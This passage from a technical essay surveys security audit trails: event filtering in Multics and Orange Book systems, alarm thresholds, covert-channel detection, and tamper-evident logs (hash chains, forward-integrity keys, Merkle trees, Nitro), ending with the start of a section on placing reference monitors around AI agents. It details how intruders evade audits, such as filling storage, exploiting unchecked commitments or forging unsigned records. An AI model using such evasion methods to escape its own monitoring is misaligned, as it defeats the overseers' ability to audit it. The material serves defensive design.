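The stronger argument for making proof easier is that larger monitors can then be verified. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor suggests using AI tools to verify widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, but still expects this to take substantial resources and wants firm plans for getting people to adopt the results. The VAX kernel is about a quarter of that size, and the policy engines that decide which tool calls an AI agent may make are far smaller.

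For a monitor of that size, the limit is now the length of the specification rather than the amount of code that experts can prove correct, because people still have to read the specification and decide whether it matches what they meant.

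## Choosing which events to record

A monitor may handle dozens of requests a second, so someone has to decide which ones the audit trail should include. In 1972 most audit schemes had grown out of accounting systems and were too inflexible to help security staff notice a break-in or work out the damage afterwards. Anderson explained that this was hard to fix because every possible measurement would be of interest at some time, but never all at once.

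Anderson wanted a system to run several audits at once, at different levels of detail. A security officer might record everything that two suspected users did, including whatever the system did on their behalf. The officer could also continuously record the use of several communication lines and log every access to the files on one disk. The next day, the officer might stop recording the lines and watch a different disk. Anderson thought that designers could add measuring points to hardware and programs at little cost. But nobody yet knew how best to connect a measurement to a person at a terminal, or how to vary what each point recorded, so he left the subject to his research program.

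### A filter behind the monitor

Fifteen years later, Brown (1987), in *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems*, set out a simple design. Brown worked at the Aerospace Corporation and wrote the report for the National Computer Security Center. The trusted computing base (TCB) handles each event in two stages:

1. It mediates the event, for instance by deciding whether a user may open a file.
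2. It checks whether the administrator has asked for events of this kind, and writes a record if so.

A system that records everything can skip the second-stage check. Otherwise the check runs on every event that could go into the trail, so it has to be fast. Brown suggested keeping a bitmap in protected memory, with two bits for each type of event, one for successes and one for failures. If the failure bit for opening files is on and the success bit is off, the system records only refused attempts to open files. A system with 60 types of event needs 120 bits, or 15 bytes.

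The administrator may want different records for different users, so each user has a separate map. The maps for a thousand users take 15,000 bytes in all, and the system can keep most of them on disk. It loads a user's map when someone enters that user's name, before checking the password, so the map can also control whether failed logins are recorded.

An administrator can select events in four ways, alone or in combination:

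- by type, such as failed accesses or changes to permissions
- by user or group
- by object, such as the file that lists registered users
- by an attribute of the object, usually its security level

Selecting by type gives the most control over volume, because successful accesses produce most of the records. Selecting by object is useful for exceptions. The administrator can record every access to the audit trail, regardless of the other rules, and never record the use of common library programs. Brown recommended letting these rules cover whole directories, so that they apply to a new file in a sensitive directory as soon as it is created.

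Only the administrator should be able to change the filter. Ordinary users shouldn't be able to find out whether the system records a particular operation, though Brown conceded that they might do so by timing the operation. They should still know that auditing exists, because it can't deter people who don't know about it.

Administrators can also abuse the filter. The National Computer Security Center advised that administrators should not be able to exclude themselves from the trail. It also suggested letting one person turn auditing off and only a different person turn it back on. That way, an administrator working alone couldn't turn auditing off, misuse the system and turn it back on to avoid notice.

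Multics, which Honeywell was preparing for a B2 rating, had a more compact filter. Margulies (1984), in *Security Audit Trails*, a design document for that work, argued that letting administrators choose any arbitrary set of events would be hard both to build and to use. The design divides frequent events finely and rare ones coarsely. For segments, for example, one setting covers granted requests and another covers refused ones. Each has four possible values:

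| Value | What the system records |
|---|---|
| none | Nothing |
| modify_access | Changes to permissions |
| modify | Changes to permissions, contents or other attributes |
| read | All of these, and reading |

Each value takes two bits. Directories, devices, the remaining user objects and administrative operations have similar pairs of settings. With a few single-bit flags for things like covert channels, the whole filter takes 24 bits and fits in one 36-bit Multics word. The system records certain especially important operations regardless of the filter's settings.

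Margulies also proposed thresholds based on classification, so that a site could ignore accesses to less sensitive objects. The obvious test would record an access only if the object's class dominates the threshold. But if the threshold is Secret with the NATO category, a Top Secret file in the ATOMIC category doesn't dominate it, and the system would ignore the more sensitive file. The design therefore records the access if

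level(object) ≥ level(threshold), or the two share at least one category.

The Top Secret file now passes because of its level, and a Confidential NATO file passes because of its category.

### Where the recording call belongs

A filter can only select events that code reports to it. In the older parts of Multics, each program that served users' requests called one utility to find the object and another to look up the user's access, decided whether to allow the operation, checked the audit flags, and called a third utility to write the record. Margulies objected that an evaluator would have to verify each of these programs separately.

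Multics had large gaps in its auditing. According to the Multics Technical Bulletin *B2 Security*, the core of the supervisor didn't record successful accesses, and the system's administrative software did no useful auditing. Margulies found that Multics also kept no record of deletions and logged operators' actions without identifying the operator.

The new design gave each part of the TCB a single routine for finding objects, checking access and writing records. A request to delete a file would go as follows:

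1. The program that received the request passes the routine the operation, the user and the file's name.
2. The routine translates the name into the system's own pointer to the file.
3. It checks whether this user may perform this operation on this file.
4. It consults the filter and, if necessary, records the success or failure.
5. If the routine approves, the program deletes the file.

In Multics, a programmer can't easily forget the check or the record, because the routine that locates the file also does both. The Linux hooks described earlier don't have this advantage. But Multics records a success before the work starts, so the record shows only that the system granted the request, and the deletion could still fail.

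The routine has to be told which operation the user wants so that it can apply the right rule. It also has to be told when a program is only searching. The Multics linker, which finds the code that a program calls, may encounter several inaccessible segments before it finds the right one. Recording each of these as a violation would fill the trail with refused attempts that no user meant to make. Searches therefore use a special operation that turns off the recording of refusals.

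*Restructuring Directory Control* (Loepere, 1984) describes the first application of this design, to the code that manages directories. In *Ring 0 Auditing*, Sharpe adds a common auditing module for ring 0, with separate entry points for checking whether to record an event and for writing the record.

AIX, IBM's version of UNIX, is less centralized. According to IBM's *Auditing subsystem*, the kernel modules and trusted programs that detect events are spread throughout the TCB and all report to one logger in the kernel. The single logger can keep the records consistent, but an evaluator still has to check that every module and program reports what it should.

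In the VAX security kernel, Karger and colleagues barred each layer from calling the layers above it, so code beneath the audit layer couldn't call it to write a record. An event in that code could be recorded only if a layer above the audit layer detected and reported it. Designers who want both strict layering and complete records therefore have to put the audit layer below all the code that makes security decisions.

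The kernel's records also couldn't be more detailed than its checks, which didn't distinguish between files on a virtual disk. The guest operating system was outside the TCB, so an auditor could trust its trail less than the kernel's, but would often need the guest's trail to answer a question about a particular person.

Services that act for other people cause a similar problem. If a print server opens a file for an analyst, a record that names only the server doesn't show who the file was opened for. The Multics format can record both the process that performed the operation and the user it acted for. It also records the ring the request came from, so an auditor can tell the actions of trusted code from those of the user's own programs.

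Some information should stay out of the audit trail. People sometimes type their password where the system expects their name. If the system records unrecognized names, anyone who reads the trail can see those passwords. The National Computer Security Center recommended leaving out both attempted passwords and unrecognized names. It accepted that recording the names would make break-ins easier to detect, and thought the risk of exposing a password was smaller on terminals with clearly marked fields for each entry.

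### What each class must be able to record

The Orange Book requires more of the audit trail in each class from C2 to B3, and A1 adds nothing.

| Class | Events the system must be able to record | Other new requirements |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Logins, opening files and starting programs, deletions, printing, and the actions of operators and administrators | Selection by individual user. Each record gives the time, user, type of event, result and, where relevant, the object or terminal |
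| B1 | Overriding the classification labels on printed pages, and changing the security level of a device or communication line | Selection by the object's security level, which the record must include |
| B2 | Events that could exploit a covert storage channel | None |
| B3 | Events that may signal an imminent violation, and taking on the role of security administrator | Immediate warnings, and action if the events continue |

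The standard requires only the ability to record these events. As Brown pointed out, a system could meet it with every audit flag turned off. The evaluators rated what a product could do, and each site decided how much of that capability to use.

A C2 system must be able to record failed attempts to open a file, but it need not be able to record attempts to open a file that doesn't exist, because no protected object is at risk. At B2 these attempts matter, because one program can signal to another by creating and deleting a file that the other keeps trying to open.

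If testers found a flaw in a B1 system, the designers were allowed to record every use of the faulty mechanism instead of fixing it. From B2 upward, they had to fix it.

### Filtering before or after the event

Brown's filter is a form of pre-selection, which means deciding before an event whether the system will record it. With post-selection, the system records everything, and the auditor later uses queries to choose which records to read. The Orange Book requires that the administrator be able to "selectively audit" particular users. Margulies noted that Multics programmers used "audit" to mean collecting data, while in the Orange Book it meant reviewing data. Either kind of selection therefore meets the requirement, and a system can offer both.

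The case for pre-selection is cost. Suppose a system handles 50 recordable events a second and each record takes 100 bytes. Recording everything produces

50 × 100 × 86,400 = 432,000,000 bytes,

or 432 MB, a day. A filter that keeps 5 percent of the events reduces this to 21.6 MB. In the 1980s the difference could decide whether the trail fitted on the available disks. Today either amount is easy to store, though a busy modern system may produce far more than 50 events a second.

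Writing records also takes processor time. A Multics Technical Bulletin on an earlier version of the auditing software put this at between half a millisecond and one millisecond per record, or 2.5 to 5 percent of a processor at 50 records a second. The bulletin also warned that a user could slow the whole system by deliberately repeating an operation that the system records.

Post-selection is better for investigations, because it is hard to predict which events will turn out to matter. Brown gives the example of a query for all failed attempts by three users to open files between 6:00 and noon. An administrator might run it if they suspected that two of the users were passing data through a timing channel. At 50 events a second, those six hours produce 1.08 million records, or 108 MB. If the software indexes records by event type, it can find the failures without scanning every record.

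If a filter had excluded one of the three users that morning, the query would return nothing for that user, just as it would if the user had made no failed attempts. The system should therefore record every change to the filter, so that an auditor can tell which filter was in force at the time.

The query software has to suit the people who use it. Brown expected the security officer of a large mainframe to be an administrator with little programming experience, who would need standard reports. On a minicomputer, the officer was more likely to be a systems programmer, who could write new queries. Some systems store coded entries because full records take up too much space, so the software may also have to expand the codes into readable text. Some sites keep separate trails for users and administrators. An investigator may need to merge these trails, which works only if the clocks used to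 timestamp them agree.

The audit trail is as sensitive as the most sensitive data on the system, so query software that produces a report with a lower classification is moving information downward and needs the same trust as the print spooler discussed earlier. Brown doubted that anyone could verify a commercial database program for this purpose, because such programs were too complex. He preferred to have the security officer check and release each report by hand.

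Where recording everything uses too many resources, random checks are a reasonable compromise. Brown suggested dividing the users into ten groups and recording everything each group does on one randomly chosen day every two weeks. If all users are equally active, this produces a fourteenth of the full trail, or about 31 MB a day in the example above.

Suppose a clerk misuses the system on one day in every two weeks. The chance that this is the day of the check is 1/14, or about 7 percent. Over a year of 26 such periods, the chance that at least one check falls on a day of misuse is

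1 − (13/14)²⁶ ≈ 0.85.

The clerk has a slightly better than even chance of leaving evidence in the trail within 20 weeks, and about an 85 percent chance within a year. But someone who copies the whole personnel file on a single day has a 93 percent chance of avoiding the check.

The calculation assumes that an auditor will recognize the misuse in the records and that the clerk can't tell when the checks happen. If recording makes the system noticeably slower, the clerk can wait for a faster day. Worse, a clerk who notices a check on the third day knows that there won't be another until the next two-week period begins. A site could avoid this second problem by drawing lots separately for each day, so that noticing one check doesn't help the clerk predict the next.

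### Rebuilding the system's history

Sometimes an auditor wants to know the system's exact state at a certain moment, such as who could read the payroll file at 9:30. In *A Model of Security Monitoring*, Bishop (1989) worked out what a log must contain to answer such questions.

A log can record states or changes. A program that lists everyone's permissions each night is logging states, while a kernel that records each call to change a permission is logging changes. Let σ₀ be the relevant part of the system's state at the start, here the permissions on the file, and let τᵢ be the effect of the i-th change. The state after k changes is

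σₖ = τₖ(… τ₂(τ₁(σ₀)) …).

The auditor starts with σ₀ and applies each change in order. For this to give the true history, the log has to meet four conditions:

1. The state it covers must include everything needed to work out the next state.
2. Each record must correspond to only one possible event or state.
3. The log must include the initial state.
4. After every change, it must record either the new state or the action that caused the change.

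The first condition fails if, for example, the log covers file permissions but some users can write directly to the part of the disk where the system stores those permissions. Those users could change a permission without making any of the calls that the system records. Bishop found that the third condition often fails because designers are looking for attacks and either don't record the initial state or assume it was secure.

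Filtering can break the fourth condition. Suppose the filter records Ann's actions but not those of Dan, an administrator.

| Time | Event | Who can read the file | Who can read it according to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The system records the initial state | Ann | Ann |
| 9:00 | Ann gives Bob access | Ann, Bob | Ann, Bob |
| 9:10 | Dan gives Carol access | Ann, Bob, Carol | Ann, Bob |
| 9:20 | Ann removes Bob's access | Ann, Carol | Ann |

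The missing record makes the reconstruction wrong from 9:10 onward, and nothing in the log reveals the error. Every record in it is true.

A filter can safely leave out events that don't change the state an auditor wants to reconstruct. To reconstruct permissions, the auditor needs the initial state and every later permission change, but not records of file reads. In Multics, this requires at least the modify_access setting for granted requests, for all users and all kinds of object. But to find out who has seen the payroll file, the auditor needs a record of every successful read. Administrators have the most reason to filter out these records because there are so many of them.

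Brown described another harmless kind of omission. If a program can reach a point in only one way, a record of its arrival implies all the steps that led there. In the highly structured systems of class B3 and above, designers could analyze the possible paths and record only such points. The query software would then fill in the omitted steps.

Recording states alone is rarely enough. A system changes too quickly for programs to record its whole state after each change, so they record it at intervals. A nightly list of permissions won't reveal an attacker who gains access at 1:00, copies a file and restores the old permissions at 1:10. The list also doesn't show whether a permission was changed through a normal system call or by writing directly to the disk.

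With both kinds of log, an auditor can apply each day's recorded changes to the previous night's list and compare the result with the new list. In the example above, the comparison would show that Carol had gained access without a record. It wouldn't reveal Dan's part in this, and it would miss an unrecorded change that someone had reversed before the next list was made.

### Alarms

An auditor who reads the trail once a week will learn of most attacks too late to stop them. From class B3 upward, the system must warn the security administrator immediately when certain events pass a threshold. If the events continue, the system must take the least disruptive action that ends them. It might lock a terminal or stop a process, and shut down the whole system only as a last resort.

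Brown listed three kinds of event that must raise an alarm: repeated failed logins, the use of covert channels, and invalid states that the evaluators have identified, such as a privileged program stored where none should be. Repeated failures to open files do not require an alarm, because the monitor will keep refusing the attempts and no violation is imminent. Brown still thought an alarm for them useful, because the user may be looking for a file that its owner has left open to everyone by mistake, and the monitor would allow access to that file.

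Bishop calls auditing responsive when its results change the system's state. One example is a login program that waits xⁿ seconds after the n-th failed attempt. With x = 2, the wait after the tenth failure is 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. This slows someone guessing passwords and barely affects a user who mistypes once. But the analysis has to run while people are using the system, and an attacker who takes control of the response can use it for other purposes.

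Whether to record the use of a covert channel depends on the channel's speed. The National Computer Security Center required B2 systems to audit storage channels that carry more than ten bits per second, and recommended that they be able to audit those that carry more than one bit every ten seconds. At B3, use of a timing channel that may exceed ten bits per second counts as a sign of an imminent violation. The file-table channel in Secure Xenix, at about 47 bits per second, is well over the limit. A channel running just below ten bits per second could still leak the 512-bit key mentioned earlier in under a minute.

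A single use of such a channel is weak evidence of a leak, since any program may find the file table full. Brown therefore wanted the system to record the action only when a process repeats it often enough to send a significant amount of information. In the Xenix channel, each failed attempt to open a file sends a 1. If ones and zeros are equally common, a process sending ten bits per second causes about five failures per second, and the system could raise an alarm when failures reach that rate.

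A sender can convey more information per failure by encoding data in the position of each failure. Suppose the two programs divide their attempts into groups of 16, with exactly one failure in each group. The failure can fall in any of 16 positions, so it carries four bits. At about 47 attempts per second, this sends nearly 12 bits per second with only three failures per second. An alarm set at five failures would miss it. To choose a safe threshold, designers have to work out the most information that a given number of failures could carry.

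Lowering a threshold brings more false alarms, and hostile events are so rare that even a small error rate matters. Suppose 20 of every million events are hostile. An alarm detects all 20, but also goes off for 0.1 percent of the harmless events:

- true alarms: 20
- false alarms: 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are true: 20 / 1,020 ≈ 2 percent

At 50 events a second, the administrator would get about three false alarms a minute. Bishop warned that people miss important results among many irrelevant ones, and that mechanisms that hide the irrelevant ones usually hide something important too. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.002 percent, or one alarm for every 50,000 harmless events.

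Counting repeated events helps distinguish attacks from harmless mistakes, because a mistake is less likely to happen five times in a row than once. It helps less than it would if the mistakes were independent. A user who has forgotten a password will fail repeatedly, just like an intruder who never knew it, and the administrator may have to call the user to find out which it is.

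## Protecting the recorded trail

An auditor needs the trail most when an intruder has broken into the system that writes it. The National Computer Security Center required the trusted computing base (TCB) to protect the trail, the code that records events, and the switch that turns recording on and off. This protection keeps out ordinary users, but an intruder who takes over the TCB can rewrite the records of the break-in. Brown wrote that audit records protected only by ordinary file permissions are as vulnerable as any other file.

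Bishop observed that an intruder can conceal a change by altering one record in a log of changes. If the log instead records states, such as a nightly list of permissions, the intruder has to alter every list that would show the change.

### Putting the trail out of reach

In 1987, Brown suggested protecting the trail by writing it to a device that can't read it back, such as a tape drive with its read head disabled or an optical disk writer with no reading mechanism. An intruder can't use such a device to read the records or find the one to change. The auditor can't read them there either, so someone has to carry the tape or disk to another machine. To reduce the delay this causes, the National Computer Security Center suggested giving the security administrator a copy of each record on its way to the device.

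This protects only the records that have reached the device. Before that they wait in a buffer in memory, where an intruder who controls the TCB can change them. The intruder can also write false records or stop the recording, though a long gap in the records would suggest a break-in. Brown recommended recording attempts to read or change the TCB's own memory on a special device, such as the operator's printing console, so that the first attempt would be on paper even if the attack then succeeded.

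Brown considered the current buffer the most vulnerable part of the trail. He recommended a double buffer, in which the system fills one half while it writes out the other. A double buffer is less likely than a circular one to lose records under heavy use, but it may give designers two areas to protect. He also suggested keeping a running checksum, a short value computed from the buffer's contents. If the checksum is wrong when the system writes out the buffer, the system adds a record marking the buffer as suspect and listing everyone using the machine at the time.

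Brown thought an intruder would be unlikely to manage to rewrite the checksum. That depends on where the system keeps it, because computing it takes no secret. Suppose a buffer holds records r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the checksum is

c = H(r₁ ∥ r₂ ∥ r₃).

An intruder who replaces r₃ with r₃′ can compute H(r₁ ∥ r₂ ∥ r₃′) and store the result in place of c. The system's check then passes. A stronger hash function wouldn't help, since the intruder only has to use the function as intended.

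The National Computer Security Center also suggested forwarding the trail to a separate processor. Bishop worked out that an intruder on the main computer can't erase records it has already sent, or tamper with the software that analyzes them, if the audit machine is in a locked room, accepts only authenticated messages and offers no way to delete one.

The logging software is still on the main computer, though. The audit machine can easily detect if an intruder turns it off, and the analysis software should discard the records if the intruder makes it send a flood of genuine but irrelevant ones. The most dangerous attack is to make it send plausible false records, because the audit machine has no other source of records.

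If the audit machine only reports to a person, it can print its findings or write them, encrypted, to a floppy disk, so they never pass through the main computer. If it responds automatically, for instance by blocking a login, it has to send instructions back to the main computer, and an intruder can then also attack the software that receives them. Automatic response is therefore faster but leaves the site more exposed.

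### When the storage fills

Even a well-protected trail can run out of space. Brown expected a small minicomputer to need its audit medium archived about once a day, and a large machine perhaps every hour. The system has to warn the operator in time. If nobody acts, the two 1987 reports offer these choices:

| Response | Effect on users | Effect on the trail | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until someone makes space | All work stops | Stays complete | Any user who can fill the trail can stop the system |
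| Delay or slow actions that need recording | Work slows down | Stays complete | The same, in a milder form |
| Write to temporary storage | None at first | Stays complete until that fills too | The temporary copy needs equal protection |
| Continue without recording | None | Has a gap | An intruder can fill the trail and then act unrecorded |

An attacker may be able to fill the remaining audit storage quickly. If 100 MB of space remains and each record takes 100 bytes, a program that causes 1,000 recorded events a second will fill it in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the system halts when the space runs out, every other user is shut out, and if it keeps running, the attacker can act for a period without leaving an audit trail.

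In Brown's version of the last option, the system notifies all users that recording has stopped. He called this particularly dangerous because it also alerts any intruders, but he accepted it for times when no sensitive files or devices are available. He wanted systems to offer at least two of his options and let the administrator choose. A site with Top Secret files should probably halt, while a hospital whose staff need patients' records immediately might reasonably accept a gap in the record.

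Records can also arrive faster than the device can write them, even when it has plenty of space. The system could delay other processes, shut down, or report the loss on the console. If such losses were about as rare as serious faults in the storage medium, Brown preferred to let the system continue and write a record of the loss, so that an auditor would at least know where the gap was.

A power failure can destroy records too. The National Computer Security Center advised administrators to copy the trail to a removable medium from time to time. After a restart, they should also check that the system is still using the audit settings chosen before the failure.

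### Separating the auditor from the administrator

Administrators can damage the audit trail with the access they already have. The National Computer Security Center warned that they could switch off auditing and use their access to login information to commit crimes under someone else's name. It recommended making a different person responsible for auditing, with separate functions, databases and access rights. If one person did both jobs, nobody could hold that person to account.

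The Orange Book didn't require a separate auditor. In classes C2 and B1, operators could do everything, including the auditor's work. B2 systems had to separate operators from administrators, and B3 systems had to identify the security administrator's functions, but the security administrator could still be the auditor.

Assigning administration and auditing to different people achieves little if the administrator can still replace the system's software or swap its disks. The auditor needs something the administrator can't reach, such as another copy of the trail or a secret for checking it.

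### Keys that the machine destroys

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a checksum that depends on a secret key. Given a key K and a message M, it produces a short tag, MAC_K(M). Someone without K can't feasibly produce the right tag for a different message, so the attack on Brown's checksum no longer works. But the machine needs the key whenever it writes a record, so an intruder who seizes it will find the key in memory and can then produce new tags for the entire trail.

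In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed regularly changing the key that authenticates log records and destroying the old one. The machine computes each new key from the last with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An auditor who has the first key can work out all the later ones. An intruder who seizes the machine and finds the current key can't work out the earlier ones, and so can't alter records written before the seizure without being detected. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity.

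Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a complete logging scheme on this idea. They published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The log is on an exposed machine, and a trusted machine elsewhere checks it later. When the log is opened, the two machines share a random secret, A₀. To write record number j, with data Dⱼ and type Wⱼ, the exposed machine does the following:

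1. It derives an encryption key, Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ), and encrypts the data to get Cⱼ.
2. It extends a hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ, Wⱼ).
3. It computes a tag on the chain's new value: Zⱼ = MAC(Yⱼ), using Aⱼ as the key.
4. It writes Wⱼ, Cⱼ, Yⱼ and Zⱼ to the log.
5. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and destroys Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

Each value in the chain depends on all the records before it, so a correct tag on one record also confirms the earlier ones.

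Suppose the machine opens a log and then writes four records. An intruder takes control just after the third.

| Record | Event | Key for the tag | Does the intruder have the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann logs in | A₁ | No |
| 2 | Ann's account starts an unknown program | A₂ | No |
| 3 | The program gains an administrator's rights | A₃ | No |
| 4 | Whatever the intruder chooses to write | A₄ | Yes |

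The intruder would like to hide the break-in and has several ways to try:

- **Change record 3.** The intruder can compute a new chain value, because the hash needs no secret. But the tag needs A₃, and getting A₃ from A₄ means reversing H.
- **Delete record 2.** The chain value in record 3 depends on record 2, so the two no longer fit together. Repairing record 3 again requires A₃.
- **Delete record 3 and end the log there.** The tags on records 1 and 2 are still correct. But every finished log must end with a closing record, and one placed straight after record 2 would need a tag made with A₃. The shortened log therefore can't have a valid ending.
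- **Write a false record 4.** This works, because the intruder has A₄.

The trusted machine detects the first three attempts by recomputing all the keys and chain values from A₀ and comparing the tags. A missing closing record shows that something went wrong, but a crash could also be the cause.

Deleting the whole log doesn't help the intruder, because the trusted machine already has A₀ and expects a log. An intruder might claim that the opening exchange never finished and that no log was started. To prevent this, the exposed machine writes a record and closes the log if the trusted machine's reply doesn't arrive in time.

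The intruder can't read the first three records either, because the machine has destroyed the values used to derive their encryption keys. Separate encryption keys also let an outside reviewer see part of the log. The reviewer checks the hash chain without decrypting anything and asks the trusted machine to confirm the last tag. The trusted machine then supplies keys only for the record types the reviewer may read. A reviewer who lies about a record's type gets a key that doesn't work, because each key is derived partly from the record's type.

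A record is protected only once the machine destroys its key. An intruder who takes control after step 4 but before step 5 can still rewrite the latest record. The scheme also can't stop an intruder from deleting records. Preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a printer.

Schneier and Kelsey noted that a machine with a fast, reliable connection could send every record to the trusted machine at once. They designed their scheme for machines that connect only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that communicates with a bank's computer. The more often the designer expects break-ins, the more often the machine should send its log. Exposed machines can also record each other's latest chain values, so an intruder who wants to change one machine's history also has to contend with the copies of those values in other machines' logs.

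### Logs that many people can check

The trusted machine can check a log because it has A₀, but anyone with A₀ can also forge one. This scheme is acceptable within an organization that trusts its auditor, but less suitable when several companies rely on a log run by another company that might be dishonest from the start.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log in which clients send events to a logger that nobody has to trust. After each event, the logger signs a commitment, a short value that depends on the entire log so far. Auditors then ask the logger to prove that particular records are still in the log and that its commitments are consistent with each other.

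The latest value in a hash chain could serve as the commitment, but to connect an old record to it, the auditor would need every link between the two. In a log of 80 million events, that means 40 million hashes on average for a randomly chosen event.

Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree instead. Let hᵢ be the hash of record i. The logger hashes these values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. For four records,

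root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the logger supplies the record, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor computes h₃ from the record, combines it with the supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares that root with the signed commitment. A proof needs two hashes for a log of four records, and one more each time the log doubles. A log of a million records (about 2²⁰) therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

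A proof in Crosby and Wallach's growing log may need up to twice as many hashes, because it must also include the path to the newest record. Their prototype's proof for a random event among 80 million took 3,100 bytes.

The logger must also prove that it hasn't rewritten old records between two commitments. Suppose a tree has room for eight records. An auditor has the commitment from when it held three, C₃, and now receives C₇. Writing h₁₂ for H(h₁, h₂), h₅₆ for H(h₅, h₆) and □ for an empty part of the tree, these are

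C₃ = H(H(h₁₂, H(h₃, □)), □)

C₇ = H(H(h₁₂, H(h₃, h₄)), H(h₅₆, H(h₇, □))).

The logger sends h₁₂, h₃, h₄, h₅₆ and h₇. If the auditor can recompute both commitments from these five hashes, the first three records must be the same in both versions of the log. The auditor does not need to see any of the records.

A dishonest logger can still keep two logs and show them to different auditors. One log might have a break-in as record 3, and the other a print job. Each log passes all its checks, so the auditors can discover this split view only by comparing commitments. The logger then can't produce a valid proof that connects the two histories. Clients therefore have to pass each commitment on to auditors as soon as they receive it, and at least one auditor must be honest.

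Alternatively, the logger can publish its commitments where everyone sees the same ones. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish roots on a blockchain for parties that share no trusted intermediary.

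Commitments protect the log only if auditors check them. If the logger can predict that a commitment will go unchecked, it can tamper with the events it covers without being caught. Auditors don't have to check every commitment, as long as the logger can't predict which ones they will choose. If they check a random 1 percent, a logger that falsifies 500 commitments escapes detection with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

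The tree also makes it safer to delete old records when space runs short. Clients can mark events as important. The logger then marks every branch that contains an important event, and the hashes cover these marks. The logger can discard an unmarked branch, keep only its hash and unmarked status, and still prove that it deleted no event marked as important.

The prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. It could answer more than 8,000 audits a second.

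### What each method misses

| Method | Deleted final records | Two versions for two auditors | False records after seizure | Events never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once device | Prevents deletion once it has written them | Prevents this if both read the same disk or tape | Misses them | Misses them, though a long silence is suspicious |
| Separate audit machine | Prevents deletion once they arrive | Prevents this if the audit machine is honest | Misses them | Misses them, though a long silence is suspicious |
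| Hash chain without a key | Misses this unless the auditor has a later hash | Misses this unless the auditors compare hashes | Misses them | Misses them |
| Schneier and Kelsey's scheme | Detects this through the closing record | An intruder can write two versions of anything after the seizure | Misses them | Misses them |
| Crosby and Wallach's tree | Detects this if an auditor has a later commitment | Detects this if the auditors compare commitments | Misses them | Misses them |

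No method in the table can detect a well-made false record. A site can only limit the damage by discovering the seizure sooner.

Cryptography protects only the events that reach the logging code. An event that bypasses this code has no tag or place in the chain, so nothing appears to be missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. A complete record requires the system to route every access through the monitor and to put the recording call where no program can skip it.

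### Signing records fast enough

Forward integrity protects a record only if the machine signs it before the intruder takes control. Linux's standard auditing tool, Auditd, puts records in a queue and writes them out later. A fast intruder can gain full control while the records of the attack's first steps are still in the queue, and then change them.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a system called Nitro that signs each record inside the Linux kernel as the event happens. It keeps a running tag T, which it updates for each record Mᵢ with a new key Kᵢ:

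Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(Mᵢ), using Kᵢ as the key.

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. An auditor who has the starting secret can recompute the final tag and compare it with the machine's.

A single running tag, as used in the earlier system QuickLog2, can show that someone changed the log, but not where. Nitro therefore saves the current tag from time to time. If it saved these tags in readable form, the intruder who arrived after record 3 could delete that record and replace T₃ with the saved T₂, and the shortened log would pass verification. Zhao and colleagues point out that another earlier system, KennyLoggings, is open to this attack.

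Nitro instead encrypts each saved tag with a mask that it uses once and then destroys. The intruder can't recover T₂, but the auditor can recompute the mask and find the last saved tag that matches the log, which shows that everything up to that point is genuine. In tests of two known attacks, with 20 runs of each, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified records.

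They also measured how many records each system lost under seven demanding workloads, on a virtual machine with 36 logical processor cores.

| System | Tamper-evident? | Share of records lost |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | No | 0 to 4.9 percent |
| eAudit with Nitro's signing method added | Yes | 9.8 to 52.1 percent |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9 to 98.0 percent |
| Nitro | Yes | 0 to 2.2 percent |

The second row shows that adding signatures to a fast logger isn't enough. Nitro gives each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. Its records are also much smaller, averaging 24 bytes in a mail-server test, compared with 850 for Auditd's. Zhao and colleagues report 10 to 25 times better performance than existing systems under the demanding workloads, and 2 to 10 times better under more ordinary ones such as web browsing. Because the tags are separate, an auditor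 must use timestamps to order events from different cores, so the cores' clocks must agree.

Signed records still spend some time in memory. Nitro moves them from each core's buffer to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, and from there out of the kernel every second. An intruder or a power failure could therefore destroy roughly the last 1.2 seconds of the trail. The tags would reveal the intruder's deletion but couldn't restore the records. Records on disk can also be deleted unless the disk is write-once, and Zhao and colleagues suggest combining signing with write-once storage.

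A system called NoDrop guarantees that it loses no records, but it slows the machine's other work far more, with an average overhead more than ten times Nitro's. Designers still face Brown's choice between delaying work and losing records. If each loss were independent, a loss rate of 2.2 percent would give only about a one in 100,000 chance of losing all of three incriminating records. The risk can be higher in practice because an overflowing buffer can lose many neighboring records at once, and an intruder may be able to cause the overload deliberately.

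## Placing a monitor around an AI agent

An AI agent usually runs as an ordinary program on its user's computer. The operating system can't distinguish the agent's commands from the user's, so it allows both or neither. Giving the agent fewer rights than the user requires another check. Before adding one, a designer has to decide what the terms from operating system security refer to when the program is an agent.

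### Subject, object and trusted base

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The user has the right to make payments, which this task doesn't need. If the monitor treats the user as the subject, the agent can make payments too. The subject should instead be this particular agent working for this user on this task.

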